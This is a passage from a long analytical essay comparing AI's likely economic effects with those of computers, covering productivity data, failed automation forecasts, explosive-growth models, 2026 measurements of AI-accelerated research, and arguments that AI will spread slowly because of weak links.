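Another difficulty is that each person imagines losing the service while everyone else keeps it. Students in a Dutch laboratory wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, and explained in interviews that they used it to arrange their lives with family and friends. Nobody was left out in this way in 1986, because nobody had WhatsApp. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found in 2023 that American students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed on it, but on average would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, themselves included, to leave.

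*GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) turns such valuations into a growth rate. It treats a new good as if it had existed the year before at a price just high enough that nobody would buy it, and counts the fall from that price as a gain. By this method, Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to growth in American well-being between 2004 and 2017, and better smartphones added about 0.63. The smartphone figure is much less reliable because it rests on a laboratory study of phone cameras in the Netherlands.

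Together, the two would offset about half of the 1.5-point fall in productivity growth. But that assumes nothing similar was missing before 2004, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that they have no valuations for the arrival of radio or television. The experiments show that the internet changed people's lives by more than its share of GDP suggests, but they can't establish that unmeasured gains have been larger in this generation than in earlier ones. Gordon's comparison with clean water and electric light suggests that the earlier gains were larger.

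### A late payoff or a smaller technology

If growth really did slow, there are two main explanations for why computers did not do more. One, which Paul David proposed in 1990, is that firms needed time to reorganize around computers, as factories had around electric motors. The boom that began in 1995 seemed to prove him right.

His account explains why the boom came late, but not why it was short. In Gordon's figures, total factor productivity grew quickly for half a century once electricity and engines had spread, while the computer boom lasted ten years. Syverson points out that the gains from electricity and engines came in several waves, so the computer boom might not be a one-time event. That was a fair point in 2016, but no second wave had come by 2019.

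The other account, which Gordon favours, is that computing was a smaller technology than electricity, and that slow growth after 2004 was a return to normal. It fits the adult's life fairly well, since his house, car and meals barely changed. It also fits the surprising fact, reported by Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers, that the information sector made up 4 to 5% of American GDP in 2016, the same share as 35 years earlier. This account seems to me better supported by the evidence up to 2019, though AI could still undo it. If AI turns out to be the missing second wave, people in 2066 may see it as the last stage of the computer revolution and not as a separate change, which would make it hard to say whether AI changed more than the computer did.

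### The automation scare of the 1960s

On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), a group of 35 people that included the chemist Linus Pauling, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about weapons, human rights and above all "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. Michael (1962) had already written of a "silent conquest" in *Cybernation*.

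The committee's central claim was that the new era of production differed from the industrial era as much as the industrial era had differed from the agricultural one, which is close to the present definition of transformative AI. It predicted that machines would soon produce almost without limit and with little human help, and that productivity growth, which had averaged above 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, would speed up further. It also expected that private firms would create no significant number of jobs "in coming years" and that a permanent class of jobless people would form. Since jobs could no longer distribute income, it argued, the government should guarantee everyone an adequate income. The committee gave no more specific dates, and said that no responsible observer would try to state the exact pace.

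Private employers added more than 9 million jobs in the next five years, and unemployment fell from about 5% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969. Tax cuts and the Vietnam War helped, which suggests that weak demand, rather than machines, had caused the earlier unemployment. A commission appointed by Johnson reached a similar conclusion in 1966. Productivity growth averaged 3.0% a year from 1960 to 1973 and then dropped to 1.1% from 1973 to 1981, so the committee was wrong about the direction of the change as well as its size.

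The forecast was partly right. About 97% of American men aged 25 to 54 were working or looking for work in 1964, compared with about 89% now. Automation is probably one cause of the decline, along with trade, disability and prison records. But so many women took jobs over the same decades that the share of all adults in the labour force rose until 2000.

Other forecasters did give dates. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. At the end of that period, in 1985, a year before the adult was born, computers could not reliably recognize a spoken sentence.

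### The new economy and the fourth industrial revolution

Most forecasters in the 1990s were optimists. Technology companies sold the internet in utopian language (TIME, *What 1990s Internet History Tells Us About the AI Boom*, 2025). Many commentators argued that a "new economy" had escaped the old limits on growth and perhaps the business cycle. Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden forecast 25 years of prosperity in *Wired* magazine in 1997. James Glassman and Kevin Hassett argued in 1999 that the Dow Jones index of American shares should be worth 36,000 points and might reach that level within about five years.

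The technology-heavy Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, a recession came in 2001, and the Dow did not reach 36,000 until 2021. Schwartz and Leyden had listed ten things that might spoil their forecast, including the failure of new technology to raise productivity. Careful economists were also too optimistic. One projection from 2008, after the boom had visibly faded, still put productivity growth at about 2.4% a year for the following decade, but actual growth was about 1.4%.

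Forecasts about what people would do with the internet were more accurate than forecasts about growth. Shopping, banking and watching films online became ordinary, though generally later than investors had hoped. Sceptics also made mistakes, such as Paul Krugman's 1998 prediction that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, popularized the term "fourth industrial revolution" in 2015 and 2016. He meant a merging of AI, robotics, biotechnology and other fields, and he expected it to be unlike anything humanity had experienced. In 2015 the Forum surveyed more than 800 executives and experts about what would happen by 2025. About 79% expected driverless cars to make up a tenth of all cars on American roads, but there were only a few thousand in a national fleet of nearly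 300 million vehicles. About 58% expected a tenth of world GDP to be stored on blockchains, the shared digital ledgers behind currencies such as Bitcoin, and that didn't happen either. They came closer on internet access, which most expected to reach 90% of humanity. It reached about three-quarters.

In 2016 the World Economic Forum forecast a net loss of about 5 million jobs in 15 major economies by 2020. The United States alone added more than 10 million between early 2015 and the start of the pandemic.

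### Using this record to judge AI

Over sixty years, people who predicted that computing would upend society were usually wrong about the timing and size of the change, and some were wrong about its direction. That is a good reason to discount confident forecasts of the timing and size of AI's effects.

The failure of earlier forecasts is a fairly weak reason to think the effects of AI will be small. The machines of 1964 could run a payroll or control a refinery, but they could not read a letter and answer it. Current AI systems can hold a conversation, write software and interpret photographs, so a forecast that failed for the old machines might succeed for the new ones. But the earlier forecasters would have made a similar argument. Simon did not think of computers as narrow, and the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution cited the Secretary of Labor's view that new machines had, on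 average, the skills of a high-school graduate. Because people have long had the impression that machines were about to become general, anyone who says that this time is different needs evidence of what AI can do in real jobs.

Krugman (2026) writes in *The Economics of Technological Change* that the past provides context for scenarios about AI, but we can't use it to predict what happens next. In his later essay on the pitfalls of innovation, he adds that the computer boom, which ended disappointingly early, deserves as much weight as electricity, whose benefits came late but lasted.

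How much AI changes the life of the adult born in 1986 depends heavily on which precedent it follows. If AI repeated the computer boom, output per hour would end up about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. If the boom were twice as strong and lasted twice as long, with growth of 4.1% a year for twenty years instead of 1.5%, output per hour would end up about two-thirds higher. By this measure, AI would then clearly have had a larger effect than the computer in his lifetime, even though growth was far from explosive.

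## The argument that automated research would compress a century of change

Electric motors and computers changed how people worked, but people still had to invent every improvement to them. If AI could also do the inventing, its effect might far exceed that of even a stronger, longer computer boom. Most forecasts of very fast change depend on this possibility, and the argument for it has four steps.

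1. In the richest countries, living standards rise in the long run mainly because people find new ideas, which can be anything from a vaccine to a better factory layout.
2. Finding ideas takes skilled people, so their number limits how fast technology improves.
3. AI systems may learn to do everything that researchers do, including choosing problems and designing experiments.
4. Anyone with enough computers could copy such a system quickly, whereas a human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. Research effort could then grow much faster than the human population, and part of it could go into making more and better AI researchers.

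In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky uses the term PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", for any AI system or collection of systems that can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be narrower than AGI, since it might not be able to sell insurance or teach children. Karnofsky argues that today's computers help with innovation but can't have new ideas and arrange their own copying without people, so slow population growth limits innovation. PASTA would remove that limit. Even if the systems never became superintelligent, he argues, being as good as people at making more PASTA systems could be enough to cause an explosion in technology.

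He also sketches how developers might build it. They could train separate systems to write papers, criticize designs and judge whether a result is original, and then train further systems to manage those.

The first two steps are well supported. Software is easy to copy, although each copy needs chips and electricity to run. The third step is a forecast, and even if it comes true, the size of the effect depends on how much the extra researchers would advance technology.

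### How research effort becomes growth

Economists often use an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. In simplified form,

growth rate of technology = *c* × *R* / *A*^*β*,

where *A* is the level of technology, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. Existing knowledge helps researchers by giving them better tools, but it also means that somebody has already made the easiest discoveries. The exponent *β* combines the two effects. When it is above zero, the loss of easy discoveries matters more, and each doubling of technology multiplies the effort required for the same growth by 2^*β*.

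Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that *β* is about 3 for the American economy, so each time technology doubles, maintaining the same growth rate takes eight times as much research. American research effort had risen more than twentyfold since the 1930s, yet growth was no faster.

If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology settles at a growth rate of 4% ÷ 3, or about 1.3% a year. If technology grew faster than that, *A*^*β* would grow faster than research effort, and technological growth would slow. The opposite would happen if technology grew more slowly. Doubling the number of researchers once would therefore speed up growth only temporarily. Steady growth requires a research workforce that keeps growing, and in the long run that workforce can't grow faster than the population.

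Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) gives models of this kind about a 75% chance of correctly explaining recent growth. The United Nations expects population growth to slow, so these models imply that economic growth will also slow this century unless something like AI prevents it.

In earlier centuries, more output led to more people. Karnofsky's *The "most important century" blog post series*, on Cold Takes, illustrates this with farmers. Eight people have eight ideas, and each idea raises the harvest by half, so 8 units of food become 205 (8 × 1.5^8). That food supports 205 people, who have 205 ideas, so growth keeps accelerating.

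People in developed countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, a change Davidson dates to around 1880. More output then made people richer instead of more numerous, which broke the feedback loop in which output supported a larger population and therefore more researchers. AI would restore the loop if output could buy more AI researchers.

### The condition for acceleration

Suppose AI systems and robots can do nearly all work, and the world doubles its stock of both, including the AI systems that do research. If every other input doubled too, output would double even without new ideas, because a second set of factories can use the same designs as the first. But some inputs, such as land, are fixed, so output would rise by somewhat less. For output to double, ideas from the additional AI researchers have to make up the difference.

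| | Fixed inputs earn 10% of income | Fixed inputs earn 50% of income |
|---|---|---|
| Output after doubling machines and AI workers, with the same technology | 1.87 times (2^0.9) | 1.41 times (2^0.5) |
| Technology after doubling research effort, with *β* = 3 | 1.26 times (2^(1/3)) | 1.26 times (2^(1/3)) |
| Output after both changes | 2.35 times | 1.78 times |

If fixed inputs earn 10% of income, output more than doubles, which pays for more than another doubling of machines and AI workers, and growth accelerates. If they earn 50%, output less than doubles, each round pays for a smaller expansion than the last, and growth slows. In general, growth accelerates when fixed inputs' share of income is below 1/*β*, which is one third when *β* is 3.

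Land alone earns well under a third of income in rich countries. The share going to all inputs that can't be increased quickly would be higher if people still had to do many tasks, since labor would then be one of them. This fits the view of Davidson, who isn't persuaded that the growing difficulty of research would prevent explosive growth but finds the objection about tasks that AI can't do partly convincing.

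Meeting the condition would make growth rise, but wouldn't determine how soon it reached any particular rate. Davidson puts the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time to cause explosive growth this century at more than 30%, and the chance that it then does so at more than one in three. Together these give a chance of more than 10% by 2100, though elsewhere in the report he estimates about 30%.

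In 2021 the economist William Nordhaus reasoned that an approaching explosion in growth should already be visible in figures such as productivity, wages and capital's share of income, and he ran seven tests on American data. Five showed no movement towards an explosion, and the other two showed movement so slow that the explosion would not arrive until about 2100. His data end well before current AI systems appeared. Even so, Davidson considered explosive growth before 2040 less likely because of the tests, though he hardly changed his view of the period after 2050.

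### Software that improves itself

A faster loop might be possible inside an AI company, because it would not have to wait for anyone to build factories. If AI researchers make AI software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let *A* now stand for the efficiency of AI software. Research effort rises in proportion to *A*, so the equation becomes

growth rate of efficiency = *c* × *A*^(1 − *β*).

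Each doubling takes 2^(*β* − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if *β* is below 1 and slows if it is above 1. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about 0.7 years when *β* is 0.5 and four years when *β* is 3. AI software has its own *β*, which may be very different from the value of 3 for the whole economy.

| Doubling of efficiency | *β* = 0.5 | *β* = 1.5 |
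|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 48 months |
| All five | 2.8 years | 11.2 years |

Five doublings make the software 32 times as efficient. With *β* at 0.5, the next five would take only six months, unless the software reached some limit first. With *β* at 1.5, they would take more than sixty years.

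Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, cites estimates that doubling research effort usually more than doubles software performance, which corresponds to a *β* below 1. They still put the chance of an accelerating software loop at only about even. One reason for caution is that researchers' supply of chips for experiments was also growing quickly during past software progress, so it is hard to tell how much extra research effort would achieve with a fixed supply.

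### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse's main forecast is that AI will bring a century of technological progress within a decade, even without a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI grows 2.5-fold a year, and that each unit of that computing power can run ten times as much AI of a given ability as it could the year before. The number of AI researchers that companies could run therefore grows about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Once AI systems together do as much research as all human researchers, total research effort would rise very quickly.

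Proponents of this argument say that AI research effort is growing at least 600 times faster than human research effort, based on annual growth rates of 2,400% and 4%. Comparing percentages exaggerates the gap when one of them is so large. At these rates, AI effort would double every 2.6 months and human effort every 18 years, which is still an enormous difference of about 80 times.

MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort must rise at least 600-fold over a decade to produce a century of progress in that time. A rough check gives a similar number. Growth of 4% a year multiplies research effort about 50-fold over a century, and doing the same work in a tenth of the time takes about ten times as much effort at every stage, so the total increase is about 500-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In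 their conservative scenario, AI effort rises about ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort.

The margin is very large, but the allowance for experiments is little more than a guess. Ten million times as much thought will not shorten an experiment that takes five years however well researchers design it.

The forecast also depends on when AI matches human research effort. "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" says this is likely within two decades, and Forethought's newsletter suggests that the acceleration may begin before 2030. The paper says a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not, provided that nobody agrees to slow AI development.

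"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the speed by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. In this scenario, people walk on the Moon less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The Manhattan Project begins three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum over Cuba.

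Gains would be largest in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller where experiments are slow or expensive. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this unevenness as a reason for confidence, because fast fields can raise the average even if medicine does not advance. But a century of progress in mathematics alone would leave homes and hospitals much as they are, so average progress across fields is a poor measure of how much a person's life would change.

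In *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted in Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, Dario Amodei predicts that AI will fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". In a passage that Glenn Lockwood discusses, Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year. He runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, so he has a commercial interest in high expectations for AI.

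The 5 to 10 years begin when "powerful AI" exists. By this Amodei means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He argues that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests that a shortage of talent slows discovery more than lengthy experiments do. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

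People could have had the idea for CRISPR sooner. But hindsight makes such cases easy to notice, and they may not be typical, since some discoveries had to wait for a new instrument or a long experiment. Amodei also suggests that doubling the human lifespan to 150 years would be "on trend", because life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century. A second doubling would depend on slowing ageing.

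The four forecasts assume different things about AI and measure different kinds of change.

| | What AI must be able to do | Expected change | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | All the human work that advances science and technology | An explosion in technology, with no fixed figure | More likely than not that such AI arrives this century |
| Davidson | Replace people in most production and research | World output grows by more than 30% a year | More than 10% by 2100, with a best estimate of about 30% |
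| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Match the combined research effort of all human researchers | 100 years of technology in under 10 years | More likely than not, without an agreed slowdown |
| Amodei | Outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in millions of copies | 50 to 100 years of biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years | His "basic prediction", with no probability |

If a century of progress arrived between 2040 and 2050, the adult born in 1986 would be 64 in 2050 and the child born in 2021 would be 29. Each would have seen about 170 years' worth of technological progress by the age of 80. That would be a record at the technological frontier, but the rise in income might not be. At 2% a year, 170 years of growth would multiply income about 29-fold, while South Korea's income has risen roughly 40-fold since the Korean War.

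### Whether growth has been speeding up for millennia

Many people who expect a growth explosion also argue that growth has accelerated before. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson described world economic history as a sequence of growth modes. The economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. If another mode were faster by a similar factor, between 60 and 280, output would double every three weeks to three months. Two transitions are a very small sample, though, and Hanson claimed only that the pattern weakly suggested a new mode within the next century.

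David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a smooth curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In his 2020 model, a larger economy grows faster, as in Karnofsky's example of the farmers. According to Davidson, growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If the curve continued, output would become infinite in 2047. Nobody takes that literally, but following the curve would mean very fast growth until some limit stopped it. The model includes random variation, and its median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

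The curve fits badly in recent decades, where the data are best. Models of this kind typically imply that the world economy should already be growing at about 7% a year, roughly twice the actual rate. Davidson started from the actual rate instead, which delayed explosive growth in the model by about 40 years. If that moves the date from 2043 to the 2080s, the child born in 2021 could still see it, but it would come after the adult's 80th birthday.

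The data for the distant past are much worse. In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, argued that they are too unreliable to show a gradual acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. Many of the population figures behind them are little better than guesses. The data also fit a history in which growth stayed low for thousands of years and then rose once, over the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Davidson's analysis did find earlier acceleration, and he lists the disagreement as a subject for further research.

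Michael Kremer, whose population estimates DeLong used, tried another test in 1993. He compared five regions that had been isolated from one another since about 10,000 BC: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that started with more people should have had better technology by 1500. The ranking by initial population matched the ranking by technology exactly, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But the larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, so population may not be the reason.

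Garfinkel's criticism is a serious problem for anyone who uses the curve to predict when growth will next accelerate, because there is no trend to extend from a single jump. It weakens the argument about AI researchers much less. That argument depends on what AI will be able to do and on the returns to research, so it could hold even if growth never accelerated before 1500.

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky also draws on the long record, but for the more modest claim that growth must change at some point. He calculates that 2% growth for another 8,200 years would make the world economy about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. He considers stagnation, explosion and collapse the main possibilities. Some readers objected that creativity could improve life indefinitely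 without using more material, and he replied in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. Even if he is right, the calculation doesn't favour a change before 2101 over one in the year 5000, because 8,200 years is about a hundred lifetimes.

### Measurements of AI research in 2026

AI companies and outside researchers have begun to measure how much AI contributes to its own development. *AI是怎么"自己教自己"的？* (2026), by the Chinese technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, reports the best-known figure, which is Anthropic's own: Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase by May 2026. A share of code is a poor measure of research speed, because people may still decide what to write and check the result. *递归自我改进* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but that only 11.9% of code submissions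 involved little human interaction.

*Research acceleration* (2026), by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, estimates how often the company's AI agents, working on their own, succeed at whole tasks from its research.

| Type of task | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% in March, 35% in October |
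| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

These are internal estimates, and OpenAI says that people remain central to its research. It also asked researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of the team's headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its people can do as much as a full team without agents, the agents raise output per person by about two-thirds. But nobody had to make the trade, so the answers may be as unreliable as those about giving up search engines.

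OpenAI also scores its models on self-improvement, using tasks such as fixing research systems and running machine-learning experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 41.7%, according to 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026). OpenAI has not released the full set of tasks or their weights, so the score doesn't mean that AI can do 57.9% of a researcher's job.

The start-up Weco tested a small version of the loop. Its system AIDE² spent eight days rewriting the code of another AI agent and produced a version that beat one human engineers had tuned for two years, as 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 describes. The gains carried over to tasks that the system had not seen. But 虎嗅网 points out that Weco didn't show that the improved agent was better at making further improvements, which acceleration requires. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) surveyed the wider research and also found no proof yet of reliably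 accelerating self-improvement.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has produced the most direct outside evidence of a faster pace. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, using confidential research, interviews and performance data on unreleased models. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports METR's main finding, that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called that figure uncertain. If 80% of the added speed came from AI, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's own analysis had found no sustained doubling of its pace, and METR's estimate is just short of double.

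A pace 1.9 times as fast could come from a good tool or from the start of a self-sustaining loop. A tool that makes each researcher more productive by a fixed amount raises the pace once, while in a loop each generation of AI would raise it further. The pace would then have to keep rising even without a growing supply of chips and staff. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in 2026 that the feedback loops were "not currently strong enough" for that. Știrile ProTV reports that, according to METR, AI can't yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own at the essential stages of training. But METR also found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle that would slow progress over the next year.

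A group that included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark wrote in a September 2026 paper that, on some tentative extrapolations, AI could by mid-2028 automate research projects that take months. 虎嗅网 reports that Pachocki has also said no laboratory has solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to responsibly keep expanding at full speed for long. If developers acted on that view and agreed to slow down, a possibility MacAskill and Moorhouse exclude from their forecast, they could delay a compressed century even after AI had become capable of producing one.

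## The argument that AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies

AI could make a century's worth of discoveries in ten years and leave most people's jobs, homes and hospitals as they were, because firms and governments would still have to put the discoveries to use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect that to take decades. Their April 2025 essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, is probably the best-known alternative to forecasts of very fast change.

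Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI's effects will be small. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that AI may transform the world on the scale of electricity or the industrial revolutions. He and Kapoor reject the idea that it could do so within a year or two, and they think people can keep control of it as they have of other tools. Their dispute with writers such as MacAskill and Amodei is therefore mostly about speed.

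### From a new method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor start from a standard theory of how innovations spread. In slides for the World Bank that share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from a new AI method to its economic effects into four stages, each with its own limits on speed.

| Stage | Example from software | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
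| New methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd into the same few ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | People take time to learn, and risky uses need testing |
| Adaptation | Software made to order for each person or team | Firms have to reorganize, and laws and norms have to change |

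The gap between methods and products explains why test scores are a poor guide to economic effects. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. In *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay published in Second Thoughts, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman quotes the essay's more general claim that tasks which are easy to measure are the least like real professional work.

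Safety concerns slow early adoption. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. Failures like this make hospitals cautious, which also slows invention, because developers need to see their tools in real use to find out what goes wrong. DeepMind's AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because engineers had to test each improvement on real roads.

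Adaptation is the slowest stage. In a keynote published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan said that it takes decades and has not really begun even in software engineering, where workers took up AI early. If AI could write large programs without bugs, for example, firms might make their own software instead of buying it. He compares adaptation to AI with the forty years factories took to reorganize around electric motors.

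In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2025 to some common misreadings of their paper. They expect AI's effects to come slowly even if AI keeps improving quickly, because many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system. American air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone involved knows the delay is harmful, and better software alone would not modernize it.

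Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a recommendation as well as a prediction, since they want people to stay in charge of AI systems. Newman reduces it to a prediction that AI won't quickly become general enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies, and a choice by firms and governments not to remove human oversight to save time. A company under pressure from competitors might well choose differently. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

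### Work that AI cannot speed up

Suppose a laboratory needs 100 days for a project. Analysis and writing take 80 of them, and the other 20 go on waiting for cells to grow. If AI makes the analysis and writing ten times as fast, the project takes 28 days. If AI does them instantly, the project still takes 20 days, so the laboratory can go at most five times as fast as before. In general, if a fraction *b* of the work stays at its old speed and the rest goes *s* times as fast, then

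overall speed-up = 1 / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/*s*).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that adding processors would do little to speed up programs with steps that had to run one after another.

| How much faster AI does its part | 50% cannot be sped up | 20% cannot be sped up | 5% cannot be sped up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 1.9 times |
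| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.6 times | 6.9 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 4.8 times | 16.8 times |
| Instantly | 2 times | 5 times | 20 times |

When AI can do only half the work, it hardly matters whether it is ten or a hundred times as fast as a person. But the table also gives a reason to doubt that change will stay slow. As the part of the work that AI can't speed up shrinks from 20% to 5%, the limit on the overall speedup rises from five times to twenty. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, so a long period of disappointing results could be followed by very fast change.

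The formula's list of slow steps is fixed, but people may find ways around some of them. A laboratory that has to wait 20 days for its cells can grow a hundred batches at once, which multiplies the number of finished projects without making any single one faster. A computer model may also make some of the waiting unnecessary. A trial of whether a drug prevents dementia is harder to shorten, because people have to age before the result is known.

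### Why the cheapest tasks shrink as a share of the economy

Economists apply similar reasoning to whole economies, and call the slow tasks weak links. The idea goes back to a 1993 paper by Michael Kremer about production in which one failure can ruin everything, as a faulty rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), uses it to estimate how much AI could add to American growth. Charles Jones also devised the equation for research and growth that many forecasts of explosive growth use.

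In a simplified version of their model, an economy combines many tasks, and total output *Y* depends on the output *Y*ᵢ of each of them:

*Y* = (Σ *a*ᵢ *Y*ᵢ^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1)).

Here *a*ᵢ is the importance of task *i*, and *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Jones and Tonetti set *σ* below 1, which means that every task is essential. With *σ* at one half, the formula becomes much simpler:

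1/*Y* = Σ *a*ᵢ/*Y*ᵢ.

The arithmetic that limits the laboratory's speed also limits an economy's output. Suppose an economy needs office work and care for the sick in equal measure. If AI multiplies output per office worker by ten while output per care worker stays the same, total output rises only 1.8-fold. A hundredfold gain in office work raises total output 1.98-fold, and no gain in office work alone can more than double it.

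A task's share of the economy depends on its price as well as its quantity. Once office work is plentiful, another hour of it adds very little because care is scarce, so the price of office work falls sharply. With *σ* at one half, ten times as much office work makes each unit a hundredth as expensive relative to care. Total spending on office work falls to a tenth of spending on care, and its share of the economy drops from 50% to 9%. After a hundredfold rise in office work, its share is 1%. AI is then making rapid progress in a very small part of the economy, and nearly all the rest grows slowly. American farming changed in a similar way. Farms produce far more food than they did in 1900 and account for about 1% of GDP.

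*Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026) summarizes a talk at Princeton in which Jones and Tonetti asked how much richer Americans would be with infinite software. Their answer was about 2%, because software makes up about 2% of GDP. Programmers who moved to other work might add roughly as much again. The example is a useful warning against inferring economic growth from the progress of coding models, but it holds everything else fixed. Unlimited software might help engineers automate tasks that now need people, in which case 2% would be far too low.

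In the full model, automation produces new ideas, and new ideas lead to more automation, so growth speeds up. Jones and Tonetti ran the model forward with two sets of assumptions.

- If AI continues the pattern of automation in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. That would equal the fastest growth the leading economy has sustained.
- If the whole economy comes to automate as quickly as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, which in practice means explosive growth some years earlier.

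The second result makes it harder to use the paper as an argument for slow change. The adult born in 1986 would be 74 in 2060 and the child born in 2021 would be 39, so both would see more change in income than anyone in the past. Weak links delay the explosion in both cases. Whether it comes within a lifetime depends on how fast people automate the remaining tasks, which the model cannot determine.

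The historical estimates are also shaky. Jones and Tonetti find that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and only improved the machines they already used, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. They used ChatGPT's research tool to measure which tasks firms had automated each year. They call this measurement "heroic" and mark the paper as preliminary.

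Critics mostly dispute the assumed pace. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement to weak links, which economists take much more seriously than AI researchers do, and notes that Jones's slower path leaves output only 4% higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), argues that even the fast path is too slow. Growth on that path reaches 13% by 2040, but the blogger expects at least 30% by then because automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

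Weak links may also affect whether AI's benefits or harms arrive first. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a chain breaks when any one link does. An AI system that was superhuman only at software could bring little growth and still help someone attack the banking system. On this account, a person could live through a disaster caused by AI decades before seeing most of the benefits.

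### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

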